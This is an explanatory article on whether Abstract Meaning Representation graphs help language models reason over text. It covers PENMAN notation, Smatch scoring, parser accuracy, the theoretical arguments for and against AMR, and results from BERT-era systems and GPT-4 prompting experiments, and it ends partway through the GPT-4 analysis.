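# Do explicit meaning representations such as Abstract Meaning Representation help large language models reason over text?

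## What an AMR graph is and how it is given to a language model

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) encodes the meaning of an English sentence as a graph, a set of labelled points with labelled arrows between them. The graph shows who did what to whom and drops most of the wording. Irene Langkilde and Kevin Knight used the name in 1998 for the input to a text generator, and Laura Banarescu, Knight and eight others published the modern version in 2013. The standard collection, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) Annotation Release 3.0*, contains handwritten graphs for 59,255 English sentences, most of them from online discussion forums.

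Researchers first used these graphs in systems built on smaller language models such as BERT and T5, where the graphs helped with question answering, information extraction and summarisation. Large language models, which are networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, are harder to improve this way because they already process plain sentences well. Researchers can give them a graph by writing it as a string in the prompt. They have tried this with and without the original sentence, and their results conflict.

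### Building a graph

The AMR graph for "The boy wants to go" has three nodes, one each for the concepts of wanting, the boy, and going. The words "the" and "to" have no nodes.

Verbs can have several senses, so AMR takes its event concepts from PropBank, a lexicon that lists each verb's numbered senses and the roles its participants can fill. The entry for each sense is called a frame. The concept for wanting is want-01. For "go", the University of Colorado's *Predicate* entry lists sense 01 for plain motion, as when imports go down 33%, and sense 02 for self-directed motion, as when lawyers go to work. A boy who wants to go will move himself, so the node is go-02, as it is in the annotation release. Older texts often use go-01, which no longer fits because the current frame for sense 01 has no :ARG0, the role the boy needs to fill.

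Labelled arrows connect the nodes. In want-01, :ARG0 is the one who wants and :ARG1 is the thing wanted, so an :ARG0 arrow runs from want-01 to the boy and an :ARG1 arrow runs from want-01 to go-02. The sentence mentions the boy once, but he would also do the going, so another :ARG0 arrow runs from go-02 to the same boy node. Linguists call this reentrancy, and it is why AMR needs a graph rather than a tree. Each graph also has one root node, where a reader starts. Here it is want-01, because the sentence is mainly about wanting.

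PENMAN notation, which takes its name from a text generator of the 1980s, turns the graph into a string:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-02
      :ARG0 b))
```

The slash means "is an instance of". The letters w, b and g are arbitrary variable names. The b by itself on the last line refers back to the boy. Line breaks and indentation only make the graph easier for people to read, and many prompts put it all on one line. A graph written as a string is called a linearised graph.

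AMR also has notation for modifiers, negation and names. A modifier is attached to its noun with :mod, so "the little boy" is (b / boy :mod (l / little)). Negation is written :polarity - and applies to the concept it is attached to. On want-01 it means that the boy does not want to go, and on go-02 it means that he wants not to go. The name "Obama" becomes a person node with an arrow to a name node, which holds the string. Representing names this way makes graphs bulky. "Obama receives Netanyahu", an example from *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan, 2026), has three words, but its graph has five nodes.

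Frames also cover words that are not verbs. In an example from the Linguistic Data Consortium, "bond investor" is represented as a person who is the :ARG0 of invest-01, with bond as the frame's :ARG2. The inverse role :ARG0-of reverses the edge so that the person can be the top node. Reentrancy can also give one variable several roles. In "Pascale was charged with public intoxication and resisting arrest", Pascale is charged, drunk, resisting and under arrest, so the variable for Pascale appears four times although the name appears once.

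The role numbers mean little without the frame lexicon. The role :ARG0 is usually the doer and :ARG1 the thing acted on, but the meanings of higher-numbered roles depend on the frame. For example, :ARG4 of go-02 is the destination, while :ARG2 of describe-01 is the description given of a thing. The frames fill 5,618 files in the annotation release, and a language model given only the graph has to rely on definitions learned in training or guess.

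### What the graph leaves out

The graph for "The boy wants to go" doesn't mark tense, number or articles, so "Boys wanted to go" and "A boy will want to go" get the same graph. The designers left these out deliberately, which keeps annotation fast.

AMR also omits most quantifier scope. "Every boy owns a dog" can mean that each boy has his own dog or that they all share one. AMR treats "every" as an ordinary modifier of "boy" and gives both readings the same graph. It also doesn't distinguish events that happen from events that somebody only wants, so the go-02 node looks the same whether the boy went or only wants to go. AMR does keep explicit dates, counts and words like "possible". A successor, Uniform Meaning Representation, adds aspect, scope, person and number.

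In exchange, different wordings often share one graph. "The girl made adjustments to the machine", "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The machine was adjusted by the girl" all become

```
(a / adjust-01
   :ARG0 (g / girl)
   :ARG1 (m / machine))
```

The noun "adjustments" and the verb "adjusted" use the same frame, and AMR drops the empty verb "made". It also doesn't record the passive, because :ARG0 marks the girl as the adjuster wherever she appears in the sentence. This looks very useful for tasks like spotting paraphrases, unless two sentences differ only in something that AMR drops. Wordings with the same relations can also get different graphs because their roots differ. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, reproduces a pair from the AMR literature in which the root is the singing in "The boy from the college sang"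 and the boy in "the college boy who sang".

### Parsers and how to score them

Writing graphs by hand is slow, so most experiments use a parser, a program that produces the graph from the sentence. Researchers compare its output with a gold graph, one that human annotators wrote or corrected. The standard score for this comparison is Smatch (Cai and Knight, 2013).

Smatch breaks each graph into triples. The boy's graph has six:

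- instance(w, want-01)
- instance(b, boy)
- instance(g, go-02)
- ARG0(w, b)
- ARG1(w, g)
- ARG0(g, b)

(Some implementations add a triple for the root, which this count leaves out.) Precision P is the share of the parser's triples that are in the gold graph, recall R is the share of the gold triples that the parser found, and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the parser finds the first five triples, misses ARG0(g, b), and adds nothing. Precision is 5/5 = 1, recall is 5/6, and F1 is 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the missing triple is the one that makes the boy the person who goes. Now suppose the parser finds all the arrows but outputs go-01 instead of go-02. Five of its six triples match, so precision and recall are both 5/6, and F1 falls to 0.83. The wrong sense number lowers the score more than the missing participant does. Smatch counts every triple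 equally, regardless of its importance to the meaning.

Variable names are arbitrary, and a parser might call the boy x, so Smatch looks for the one-to-one matching of variables that gives the highest F1. Cai and Knight compare the boy's graph with that of "the boy wants the football". Each graph has three variables, so there are six possible matchings. The best makes four triples agree, out of five in one graph and six in the other, for an F1 of 0.73. Two sentences with plainly different meanings can therefore score fairly high. The number of matchings grows rapidly with graph size, and the problem is NP-complete, so the usual tool starts from several rough matchings and improves each by small swaps.

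In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) tested six current AMR parsers and two general language models with no training in AMR parsing on the 1,898 test sentences of AMR 3.0.

| System | Smatch |
|---|---|
| SPRING | 0.845 |
| MBSE | 0.837 |
| HMG-AMR-BART | 0.836 |
| IBM transition parser | 0.813 |
| IBM-Neural | 0.812 |
| HMG-AMR-T5 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.121 |
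| Ministral-14B, untrained | 0.090 |

The trained parsers score far higher than the untrained models, but training closes most of the gap. Ho fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2, a general model with only 3 billion parameters, on the AMR 3.0 training sentences, and it scored 0.804. The best specialised system Ho cites scored 0.854.

A score of 0.84 on a graph of thirty triples means roughly five wrong or missing ones. In a study by Cai and Knight, four people annotated twenty Wall Street Journal sentences, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. The parser score falls within that range, but the study dates from the early days of the notation, when annotators were still settling on conventions. Parsers are also tested on the same kinds of text they were trained on, and may do worse on chat messages or encyclopedia paragraphs.

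Bad graphs are also hard to filter out. Kumar and colleagues had each parser produce several candidate graphs per sentence and treated disagreement among them as a sign of possible error. On a scale where 0 means rejecting graphs at random and 1 means rejecting exactly the worst ones, the best parser, SPRING, averaged 0.265. This result does not show whether the parsing errors affect a language model's answers.

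### Other structures in the same experiments

AMR has some rivals, and several experiments test them alongside it.

A syntax tree describes a sentence's grammar. One kind, the constituency tree, groups words into phrases, roughly ((The boy) (wants (to go))). Another, the dependency tree, links each word to the word it depends on, so "boy" is attached to "wants" as its subject. Both keep every word of the sentence, and an active sentence and its passive have different trees. The *Abstract meaning representation (amr) 1.0 specification* contrasts AMR with syntax trees, stating that an AMR graph does not annotate individual words and that one graph may stand for any number of sentences.

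First-order logic is the formal language of "for all" (∀), "there exists" (∃), "and", "or", "not" and "if". It handles the scope that AMR drops. If each boy has his own dog, the formula is

$$\forall x\,(\text{boy}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{dog}(y) \wedge \text{owns}(x,y)))$$

and if they share one, the dog's quantifier moves to the front:

$$\exists y\,(\text{dog}(y) \wedge \forall x\,(\text{boy}(x) \rightarrow \text{owns}(x,y)))$$

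A theorem prover can compute on such formulas directly. But translating ordinary prose into them is hard, and a small mistake can change which conclusions follow.

Subject-relation-object triples, such as (Obama, received, Netanyahu), are the simplest of these representations. Knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people and things, use this format. The triples resemble those that Smatch counts, but their relations are usually ordinary words or phrases without numbered senses or roles, and a set of them need not cover the whole sentence.

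### Three ways to fill the prompt

Most of the experiments compare three input conditions. In the text-only condition, the model gets the task and the original text. The text-plus-graph condition adds the linearised graph, and the graph-only condition replaces the text with the graph. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025) use all three in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, calling them context-only, AMR-augmented and AMR-only.

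A text-plus-graph prompt for judging entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, might look like this:

```
Does the hypothesis follow from the premise?
Answer entailment, neutral or contradiction.

Premise: The boy wants to go.
Premise AMR: (w / want-01 :ARG0 (b / boy)
  :ARG1 (g / go-02 :ARG0 b))
Hypothesis: The boy goes.
Hypothesis AMR: (g / go-02 :ARG0 (b / boy))
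```

Deleting the two AMR entries gives the text-only prompt. Deleting the two sentences instead gives the graph-only prompt, where the instruction is usually changed to tell the model to treat the graph as its text. The correct answer is "neutral", since the boy may never leave. This example is difficult for AMR because the premise graph contains the entire hypothesis graph, so a model that only checked for overlap would answer "entailment".

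Some experiments use a frozen model, one that has had no training on the task or the notation. The prompt may contain no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). Raut and colleagues test prompts with zero, three and five examples. Other experiments use a fine-tuned model, one that has been trained further on examples of the task.

An ordinary AMR graph covers one sentence, so passages are harder to represent. Raut and colleagues use a second parser that builds a graph for a whole document. If a question comes with ten documents, the prompt contains ten such graphs, one after another.

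### The recurring tasks and their metrics

PAWS is a dataset of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, and the model must decide whether each pair is a paraphrase. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are not paraphrases, because the origin and destination are swapped. If an explicit record of roles helps on any task, it should help on this one.

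SNLI contains pairs of short statements, many about everyday scenes in photographs, labeled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. MNLI uses the same labels on more varied English, from fiction to telephone conversations. HANS is designed to catch models that judge entailment by shared words. In one of its pairs, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor", which does not follow. In the AMR graph of the premise, the actor is :ARG0 of pay-01, the payer, and the doctor is :ARG2, the person paid. The graph of the hypothesis swaps these roles. DocNLI uses premises that range from several sentences to a whole document, and it has no neutral label.

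SQuAD is a question-answering dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia paragraph, and version 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph does not answer. Answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from two documents, which the model must find among ten. SAMSum contains chat conversations, each with a short human-written summary.

On entailment and paraphrase tasks, researchers report accuracy (the share of right answers) or F1. As in Smatch, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but here it is calculated over labels and usually given on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common label. For questions, F1 is based on the words that the model's answer shares with the expected one. If the expected answer is "in 1066" and the model gives "1066", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and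 F1 is 67.

Summaries and translations have no single right answer, so their metrics measure closeness to a human reference. ROUGE counts shared words, shared word pairs or the longest common sequence of words. BLEU, used mostly for translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. For cosine similarity, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score reflects how nearly the two lists point in the same direction. This gives credit for a good paraphrase, which ROUGE and BLEU tend to miss, but a summary that gets the topic right and confuses who promised what to whom can still score well.

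## Why explicit structure was expected to help, and the theoretical case against

AMR appealed to the builders of language systems because a parser could extract part of a sentence's meaning in advance. The active, passive and noun versions of "The girl adjusted the machine" share one graph, so a system that learns from graphs doesn't have to learn each version separately. In *Toward Abstractive Summarization Using Semantic Representations*, Liu, Flanigan and colleagues (2015) based summarisation entirely on these graphs. Their system parsed every sentence, merged nodes that seemed to refer to the same thing, selected a smaller graph for the summary and generated text from it.

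Pretrained models such as BERT then became so good with plain text that leaving it out made little sense. Later systems kept the text and added the graph as a second input, and several beat the best text-only systems of their day.

### Gains in smaller, trained models

In *Improving Long Dialogue Summarization with Semantic Graph Representation*, Hua, Deng and McKeown (2023) worked on transcripts thousands of words long. Their program cuts a transcript into topics, parses each utterance into a graph, and joins the graphs for each topic under extra nodes for speakers and utterances. A separate tool finds expressions that refer to the same person or thing, and the program merges their nodes. A network called a graph encoder then updates each node's numerical representation using the other nodes. The summariser, which starts from the pretrained model DialogLED-base, uses the graph at the start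 of each utterance and again while writing the summary. During training, it also predicts which nodes belong in the summary.

The comparison model, DialogLED-large, was about twice the size of the graph system. On AMI, a collection of 137 product-design meetings, the graph system raised ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, from 54.15 to 55.39. On ICSI, a still smaller set of academic meetings, it raised ROUGE-2, which measures word-pair overlap, from 12.71 to 14.24. On 4,348 television episodes, ROUGE-1 rose only from 36.71 to 37.10. The gain was larger when the researchers trained on television and tested on meetings, with ROUGE-1 rising from 33.43 to 37.10 on AMI and from 30.48 to 35.43 on ICSI. Hua and colleagues think the graph protects against overfitting. A model trained on only 137 transcripts can overfit to incidental wording, most of which AMR removes.

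That's plausible, but the paper's ablation can't confirm it. Removing AMR lowered ROUGE-1 on AMI by 1.57 points, but it also removed the graph encoder, the attention to the graph and the extra training objective, leaving plain DialogLED-base. The graph also contained topic boundaries, speaker labels and coreference links that did not come from the AMR parser. Any of these could account for some of the gain.

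*A Two-Stream AMR-enhanced Model for Document-level Event Argument Extraction* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of the graph. The task is to take a word that names an event and find the event's participants and their roles anywhere in the document. In one example the word is "shipment", and the ship, the oil and the country of origin are in other sentences. The paper's system, TSAR, reads the document with two encoders. One uses the whole document as context for each word, and the other uses only the word's own sentence and the sentence with the event word. Each AMR node starts as the average of the vectors for the words it covers, exchanges information with its neighbours along the graph's edges, and passes the result back to those words. For the whole-document graph, TSAR links the root nodes of all the sentences, so words far apart in the text can be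 a few steps apart in the graph.

On RAMS, a dataset of news documents, TSAR scored 51.18 F1 against 48.64 for BART-Gen, the previous best system. On WikiEvents the scores were 69.70 and 64.57. Without the AMR module, TSAR scored 49.21 on the RAMS test set, so the graph added about two points. On the development set it added only 0.6. *An AMR-based Link Prediction Approach for Document-level Event Argument Extraction* (2023), a follow-up that takes a different approach, reports gains of similar size. In its ablation, using AMR implicitly, as TSAR does, raised the two scores for assigning roles from 68.94 and 68.04 to 70.00 and 68.36.

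In a manual check of 200 test examples, TSAR chose the right phrase but gave it the wrong role in 19 cases, compared with 46 for an older system. Role labels ought to prevent this mistake, but the two systems differ in much more than AMR, so the lower count is only weak evidence that the graph itself helped.

*Dynamic Semantic Graph Construction and Reasoning for Explainable Multi-hop Science Question Answering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used AMR graphs to choose which facts the model would read. Its system, AMR-SG, turns each question and candidate answer into a statement and retrieves 100 possibly relevant facts by keyword search. It parses the statement and the facts into AMR graphs and merges the graphs at shared concepts. It then keeps the facts that lie on paths from the question's concepts to the answer's.

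One question asks what a seismograph can describe, and the right answer is how stable the ground will be. The useful facts are that a seismograph measures the size of an earthquake and that an earthquake is a shockwave travelling through the ground. Keyword search ranked both too low because "earthquake" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The graph path ran from seismograph through tool, measure-01, size-01 and earthquake to ground.

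AMR-SG raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 77.8% to 81.6%, and on the harder ARC-Challenge from 66.47% to 68.94%. An ablation on OpenBookQA shows where the gain came from. RoBERTa is a pretrained model like BERT, and AristoRoBERTa is a version trained further on exam questions.

| Input to the model | RoBERTa | AristoRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 64.8 | 70.0 |
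| 15 facts from keyword search | 68.8 | 78.4 |
| 15 facts chosen with the graph | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| The same, plus a network over the links between facts | 74.2 | 81.6 |

Most of the graph's benefit came from selecting facts, which the model then read as ordinary text. The final step added 0.2 points for AristoRoBERTa, or one question on a test of 500. AMR-SG also discarded the labels and directions of the edges when it merged the graphs, so the graph's benefit didn't come from recording who did what to whom.

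### Doubts from the same period

Dependency trees had also helped neural models before BERT, and researchers then had to ask whether adding them to BERT still helped. In *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended BERT with a graph network over the dependency tree, placed either on top of the model or inside its attention layers. One of their tasks was semantic role labelling, which means finding each verb's participants and their roles. This is close to what an AMR parser does, so it should be a favourable case for structure.

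These are the F1 scores on newspaper text for the version inside the attention layers. Tree accuracy is the share of words that the tree attaches to the right word.

| Source of the tree | Tree accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No tree | – | 87.48 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.36 |
| Parser trained on the same kind of text | 92.7% | 87.52 |
| Human annotators | gold | 90.97 |

Gold trees raised the score by 3.5 points, but parser trees gave no improvement, even when the parser attached more than nine in ten words correctly. For recognising names, even gold trees didn't help (88.94 with them, 89.18 without). For identifying the relation between two entities, where no gold trees existed, parser trees added 0.3 points with one design and lowered the score by 4.5 with the other. Sachan and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in parser trees is "largely redundant" with what BERT has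 already learned.

Their result showed that a structure can be accurate, relevant to the task and still useless to a pretrained model. It did not settle whether syntax can help, however. *Syntax-BERT* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) built syntax trees into the same kinds of model in a different way and reported consistent improvements on BERT, RoBERTa and T5.

AMR's own record is mixed too. *A Survey of AMR Applications* (Wein and Opitz, 2024) covers more than 100 papers that use AMR for practical tasks, about half of them from 2022 and 2023. Many report beating the state of the art. In one study of multiple-choice legal reasoning, however, systems with linearised graphs did no better than text-only ones, although the two kinds of system were complementary. In a comparison of linguistic graphs for relation extraction, AMR was most useful when training examples were few. In another study,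 question-answering systems benefited most from AMR when the underlying model was small. A survey of published applications probably overstates the success rate, since negative results make less attractive papers. Even so, the pattern fits Hua and colleagues' results, where the graph helped most with little training data.

### The best representation depends on the reader

In all of these systems, some part was trained to use the structure. In *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that this training matters more than it seems to. Before testing AMR in prompts, they explained theoretically why a representation that suits a trainable model may not suit a frozen one.

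They split a task into two steps. A function g turns the input x into a representation r, and a function h computes the answer y from r:

$$p(y \mid x) = p_g(r \mid x)\; p_h(y \mid r)$$

The left side is the probability of the answer given the input. The right side contains the probability that the first step produces r and the probability that the second step produces the answer from r. Here g is the parser if r is the AMR graph, and does nothing if r is the text itself.

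Their example is a sum. Someone can write it as "Three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve" or as "388+12". A program that takes the second form and returns "400" can be short, because it adds digits and carries. A program that takes the first and returns "Four hundred" has to handle number words as well, so it will be longer. The length of the shortest program that does a job is called its Kolmogorov complexity, written K. With a trainable model, Jin and colleagues define the best representation function g* as the one that leaves the simplest job for the second step:

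$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} K(h), \qquad \text{where } h : g(x) \mapsto y$$

Here 𝒢 is the set of available representation functions, and ℋ is the set of second steps that a model could learn. For each g, the inner minimum finds the simplest h that maps the representation to the right answer. The outer "arg min" picks the g that allows the simplest h.

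No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can use the formula to score AMR directly. But a simple h should take fewer examples to learn, make fewer mistakes on new data, and hold up better when the kind of text changes. This account would predict Hua and colleagues' gains on small datasets and unfamiliar dialogue.

The formula also counts only the second step. If 𝒢 contained every possible function, the best g would solve the whole task and output the answer, so h would only have to copy it. Jin and colleagues avoid this by comparing just two representations, text and AMR. The formula still leaves out the work of parsing and the parser's mistakes, which they treat as a separate concern.

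With a frozen model there is no h to choose. The set ℋ has shrunk to a single member, the model as it comes, and that member may get answers wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with error:

$$g^*_{\text{LLM}} = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(h_{\text{LLM}}(g(x)),\, y)\big]$$

Here h_LLM is the frozen model, and h_LLM(g(x)) is its answer when it reads the representation g(x). δ measures how far that answer is from the correct answer y, and 𝔼 averages over examples. The best representation is now the one that gives this particular model the lowest average error.

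The two formulas may not select the same representation. A model trained on millions of sums in words and almost none in digits might do better with "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve", although digits are the better notation for arithmetic. Large language models are in a similar position with AMR because they have been trained on enormous amounts of English and, presumably, very little PENMAN notation. Jin and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, works. Those steps are also an intermediate representation, but they are in the kind of text most familiar to the model.

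Most experiments give the model both the text and the graph, and the formalism extends to this case. Write S for the sentence and A for its AMR graph. Any program that answers from S alone also works on the pair, once someone adds an instruction to skip the graph. If c is the length of that instruction, then

$$\min K(h_{S,A}) \le \min K(h_S) + c$$

where h_S answers from the sentence and h_{S,A} from the sentence and graph together. So for a trainable model, adding a graph should do almost no harm in principle, because the model can learn to ignore it. A frozen model has no such guarantee. It has to deal with the longer input as best it can, and it may do worse. When Jin and colleagues added graphs to GPT-4's prompts, performance fell on most of their tasks.

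### Whether a computed graph can add anything

A more general objection applies to both trained and frozen models. A parser takes only the sentence as input, so its graph can't contain information about the world that the sentence lacks. Nguyen and colleagues begin their explanation of AMR's failure with this point.

Mutual information makes the argument exact. Let Y be the answer to a question about the sentence. The quantity I(Y; S) is the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. Adding the graph gives

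$$I(Y; S, A) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; A \mid S)$$

The last term is what A reveals about Y to someone who already knows S. If A is the output of a fixed parser, anyone who knows S could run the parser and get A, so the graph reveals nothing further. The term is zero, and

$$I(Y; S, A) = I(Y; S)$$

Replacing a sentence S with its graph A cannot add information about the answer Y and may lose some: I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; S). Suppose the sentence is equally likely to be "The boy wanted to go" or "The boy will want to go", and the question is whether the wanting is in the past. The sentence provides one bit of information, which is enough to answer the question. AMR leaves out tense, so both sentences have the same graph, which provides zero bits. The sentence and graph together still provide one bit.

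The mathematics is correct, but it describes an ideal reader who can extract everything the sentence implies without effort. The factors of 8,633 add no information to the number itself, but telling someone that they are 89 and 97 saves the work of finding them. A graph can help in the same way, by doing a calculation that the model would otherwise have to do. Nguyen and colleagues accept this. They think AMR may help by making relations explicit, so that a model can extract them more easily from the text.

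This is one possible explanation for the earlier successes. TSAR shortened the route between words that were several sentences apart. AMR-SG went further and changed which facts the model read, so its input did contain new information. A large language model can compare distant words without help, and it can often fit all 100 facts in its prompt. Models that write long chains of reasoning can also work out the structure themselves. Explicit structure still saves these models some work, but probably less than it saved BERT.

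Unlike a real model, the ideal reader also knows everything relevant about English. A parser's output reflects its own training data, usually tens of thousands of sentences with handwritten graphs. If the parser has learned to read an unusual construction that the model misreads, the graph can correct the model even though it came from the same sentence. How often this happens is an empirical question, but the AMR corpus is tiny compared with a large language model's training data, so the parser may have learned little that the model hasn't.

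The argument does not apply to gold graphs, because a person wrote them. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", an annotator has to decide who has the telescope, and may use the surrounding text or common sense to do so. A model given only the sentence and the gold graph then has information that the sentence alone does not contain. Something like this may explain why gold trees helped BERT so much in Sachan and colleagues' experiments when good parser trees did not help. A gain from gold graphs therefore shows how much a perfect reading of the sentence would help, but it may be that no parser can supply one.

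### Explaining a null result

If a model does no better with text plus a graph than with text alone, there are several possible explanations. The graph may be redundant because the model already extracts the same relations from the text. The model may be unable to read PENMAN notation. The parser may have made too many mistakes. Or the model may be able to read the graph but not have learned to use it for the task. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

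| Explanation | Use gold graphs | Rewrite the graph as plain sentences | Fine-tune the model on text plus graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Unfamiliar notation | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Parser error | Gain | No gain | Little gain |
| Lack of training | No gain | Little gain | Gain |

The redundancy explanation makes the riskiest prediction, which is that all three repairs will fail. It also predicts that graphs should help weak models more than strong ones, because weak models miss more of the relations in a sentence. If the problem is instead unfamiliar notation, stronger models should benefit more, at least when frozen, because they are more likely to have learned to read AMR. Redundancy does not explain why a graph would make performance worse. That must have another cause, such as distraction by a longer prompt or a graph that contradicts the text.

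The graph-only condition helps distinguish a redundant graph from one written in notation the model can't interpret. If a model does nearly as well from the graph alone as from the sentence, it can interpret the notation, and adding the graph to the sentence probably repeats information the sentence already provides. A poor graph-only score is harder to explain, because the model may be unable to interpret the notation or the answer may depend on something AMR leaves out, such as tense.

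Unfamiliar notation and lack of training on the task are easy to confuse as obstacles to using AMR, because fine-tuning should fix both. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues objected in 2025 that prompting experiments alone can't show whether AMR is useful, because models don't necessarily know the format. Jin and colleagues likewise say that the ideal test would use a large model trained specifically for AMR. One way to separate the two explanations is to train the model only to turn graphs back into sentences, which teaches the notation but not the task. If that training alone improves performance on the task, the notation was the obstacle.

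If parser errors hurt a model, it should do worst on the sentences with the worst graphs. Sachan and colleagues found this pattern with syntax trees. When they trained their model on gold trees and tested it on parser trees, its performance on a sentence clearly depended on the quality of that sentence's tree. When they trained it on parser trees, the relationship was less than a quarter as steep. The model had apparently learned to rely less on trees that were often wrong. The table lists only a small expected gain from fine-tuning on faulty graphs because training can limit the damage from errors mostly by teaching the model to ignore the graph.

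More accurate graphs don't always help, either. AMR-SG's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 80.2%, or seven questions out of 500, when it used error-free, hand-written graphs for 1,326 core science facts and parser graphs for everything else. The researchers suspect that the annotators and the parser chose different concepts for similar meanings, which removed some links between facts. A system that matches concepts can do better with consistent mistakes than with a mixture of correct and incorrect graphs. A language model that reads one graph at a time has less need for consistency between graphs, so this result may not apply to it.

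### Explaining a gain

A gain from adding a graph needs the same scrutiny, because the graph does more than add relations. It also makes the prompt longer and more formal, repeats the sentence's main words, and usually comes with a new instruction. Any of these changes could alter the model's answer. In a two-label task such as paraphrase detection, a prompt that only makes the model answer "not a paraphrase" more often will raise accuracy if the model was using that label too rarely before.

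The usual way to check whether a graph's relations matter is a node-only control, which keeps the concept labels and removes all the relations. For "The boy wants to go", the model would get the sentence followed by "want-01, boy, go-02". If the relations are responsible for the gain, the full graph should improve results more than this list does. Nguyen and colleagues included such a control when they measured how well models predict descriptions of a sentence's relations, because they worried that merely having a formal graph in the input might make a model more likely to predict short, factual statements.

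The node-only list is shorter than the graph and has none of its brackets or role labels, so it doesn't rule out every effect of format. An experimenter could also swap :ARG0 with :ARG1 and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. A model that uses the roles should then do worse, especially on PAWS pairs that differ only in who did what to whom. But a drop in performance would show only that the model uses the roles and that wrong ones can mislead it. To show that the right ones help, the experimenter would still need to find that the model does better with the correct graph than with the text alone.

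## Adding the graph to GPT-4's prompt on five language tasks

After presenting their theory, Jin and colleagues ran the first large test of adding AMR graphs to the prompts of frozen language models. The graphs did not improve GPT-4's performance overall, and they clearly worsened it on two of the five tasks. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, which date from 2023 and earlier, but later studies of AMR and language models still take this result as their starting point.

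### The prompts and the tasks

The experiment compares a text-only prompt with a text-plus-graph prompt that Jin and colleagues named AMRCoT. Their published code first runs a parser, AMR3-structbart-L (Smatch score about 0.83), and pastes its output into the prompt. The name is a little misleading, because "CoT" stands for chain of thought and the model does not write the graph as a step in its reasoning. Neither prompt contains worked examples.

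They chose tasks that depend on sentence structure, most of which AMR had reportedly helped with before large language models. The first is paraphrase detection on PAWS. The second is translating English sentences from WMT16, a 2016 competition, into German. In the third, the model names the fallacy in a short text, choosing from 13 types such as false dilemma and circular claim. The fourth is event extraction on PubMed45, a dataset of biomedical sentences. The model reads a sentence and a proposed interaction between the molecules in it, then says whether the interaction is valid, invalid, or would be valid with two of the molecules swapped. Like PAWS, this tests whether the model assigns the participants the right roles. In the last task, SPIDER, the model turns a question into an SQL database query.

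The prompts differ in more than the graph. On PAWS, the text-only prompt asks for a yes or no and then a short explanation, while the AMRCoT prompt asks the model to explain what the two graphs have in common and how they differ before it decides. A change in the PAWS score could therefore come from the graphs or from explaining before deciding. The translation prompt tells the model that it can refer to the graph "if it helps you", but doesn't require it to. The fallacy prompt forbids any text besides the answer, so the model can't reason about the graph in writing.

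Jin and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4. They left out open models such as LLaMA and Alpaca, which could not interpret AMR notation in early trials.

### GPT-4's scores

| Task | Examples | Text only | Change with graph | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS (F1) | 8,000 | 78.25 | −3.04 | <0.001 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 5,999 | 27.52 | −0.83 | 0.07 |
| Logical fallacies (F1) | 2,449 | 55.61 | −0.49 | 0.73 |
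| Event extraction (F1) | 5,000 | 39.65 | −3.87 | 0.03 |
| Text-to-SQL (SPIDER's own score) | 8,034 | 43.78 | +0.61 | 0.44 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the graph had no effect. Only PAWS and event extraction show a statistically significant change at the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 did worse with the graph on both, although these are the two tasks where a record of roles should have been most useful.

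Most of the older models also scored lower with the graph, and some dropped more than GPT-4 did. On a variant of BLEU, adding graphs lowered text-davinci-001's translation score by 4.19 points, text-davinci-003's by 1.55 and GPT-4's by 0.72. The models' unfamiliarity with the graph notation seems to explain this pattern better than redundancy between the graph and the text, although a long string of brackets might also distract weaker models more.

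### Small averages, many changed answers

A change of half a point could mean that the graph changed few of GPT-4's answers, or that it improved many and worsened many others. Jin and colleagues therefore counted the examples on which GPT-4 went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. For translation, they counted any rise or fall in an example's score.

| Task | Helped | Hurt | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
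| PAWS | 16.5% | 20.2% | 63.4% |
| Translation | 16.5% | 21.2% | 62.4% |
| Logical fallacies | 2.0% | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| Event extraction | 4.8% | 11.7% | 83.5% |
| Text-to-SQL | 4.9% | 4.3% | 90.7% |

Adding the graph changed GPT-4's answers on more than a third of the sentence pairs in PAWS. About 1,320 answers improved and 1,610 got worse, a fairly small net loss of about 290. The graph barely changed its answers on logical fallacies.

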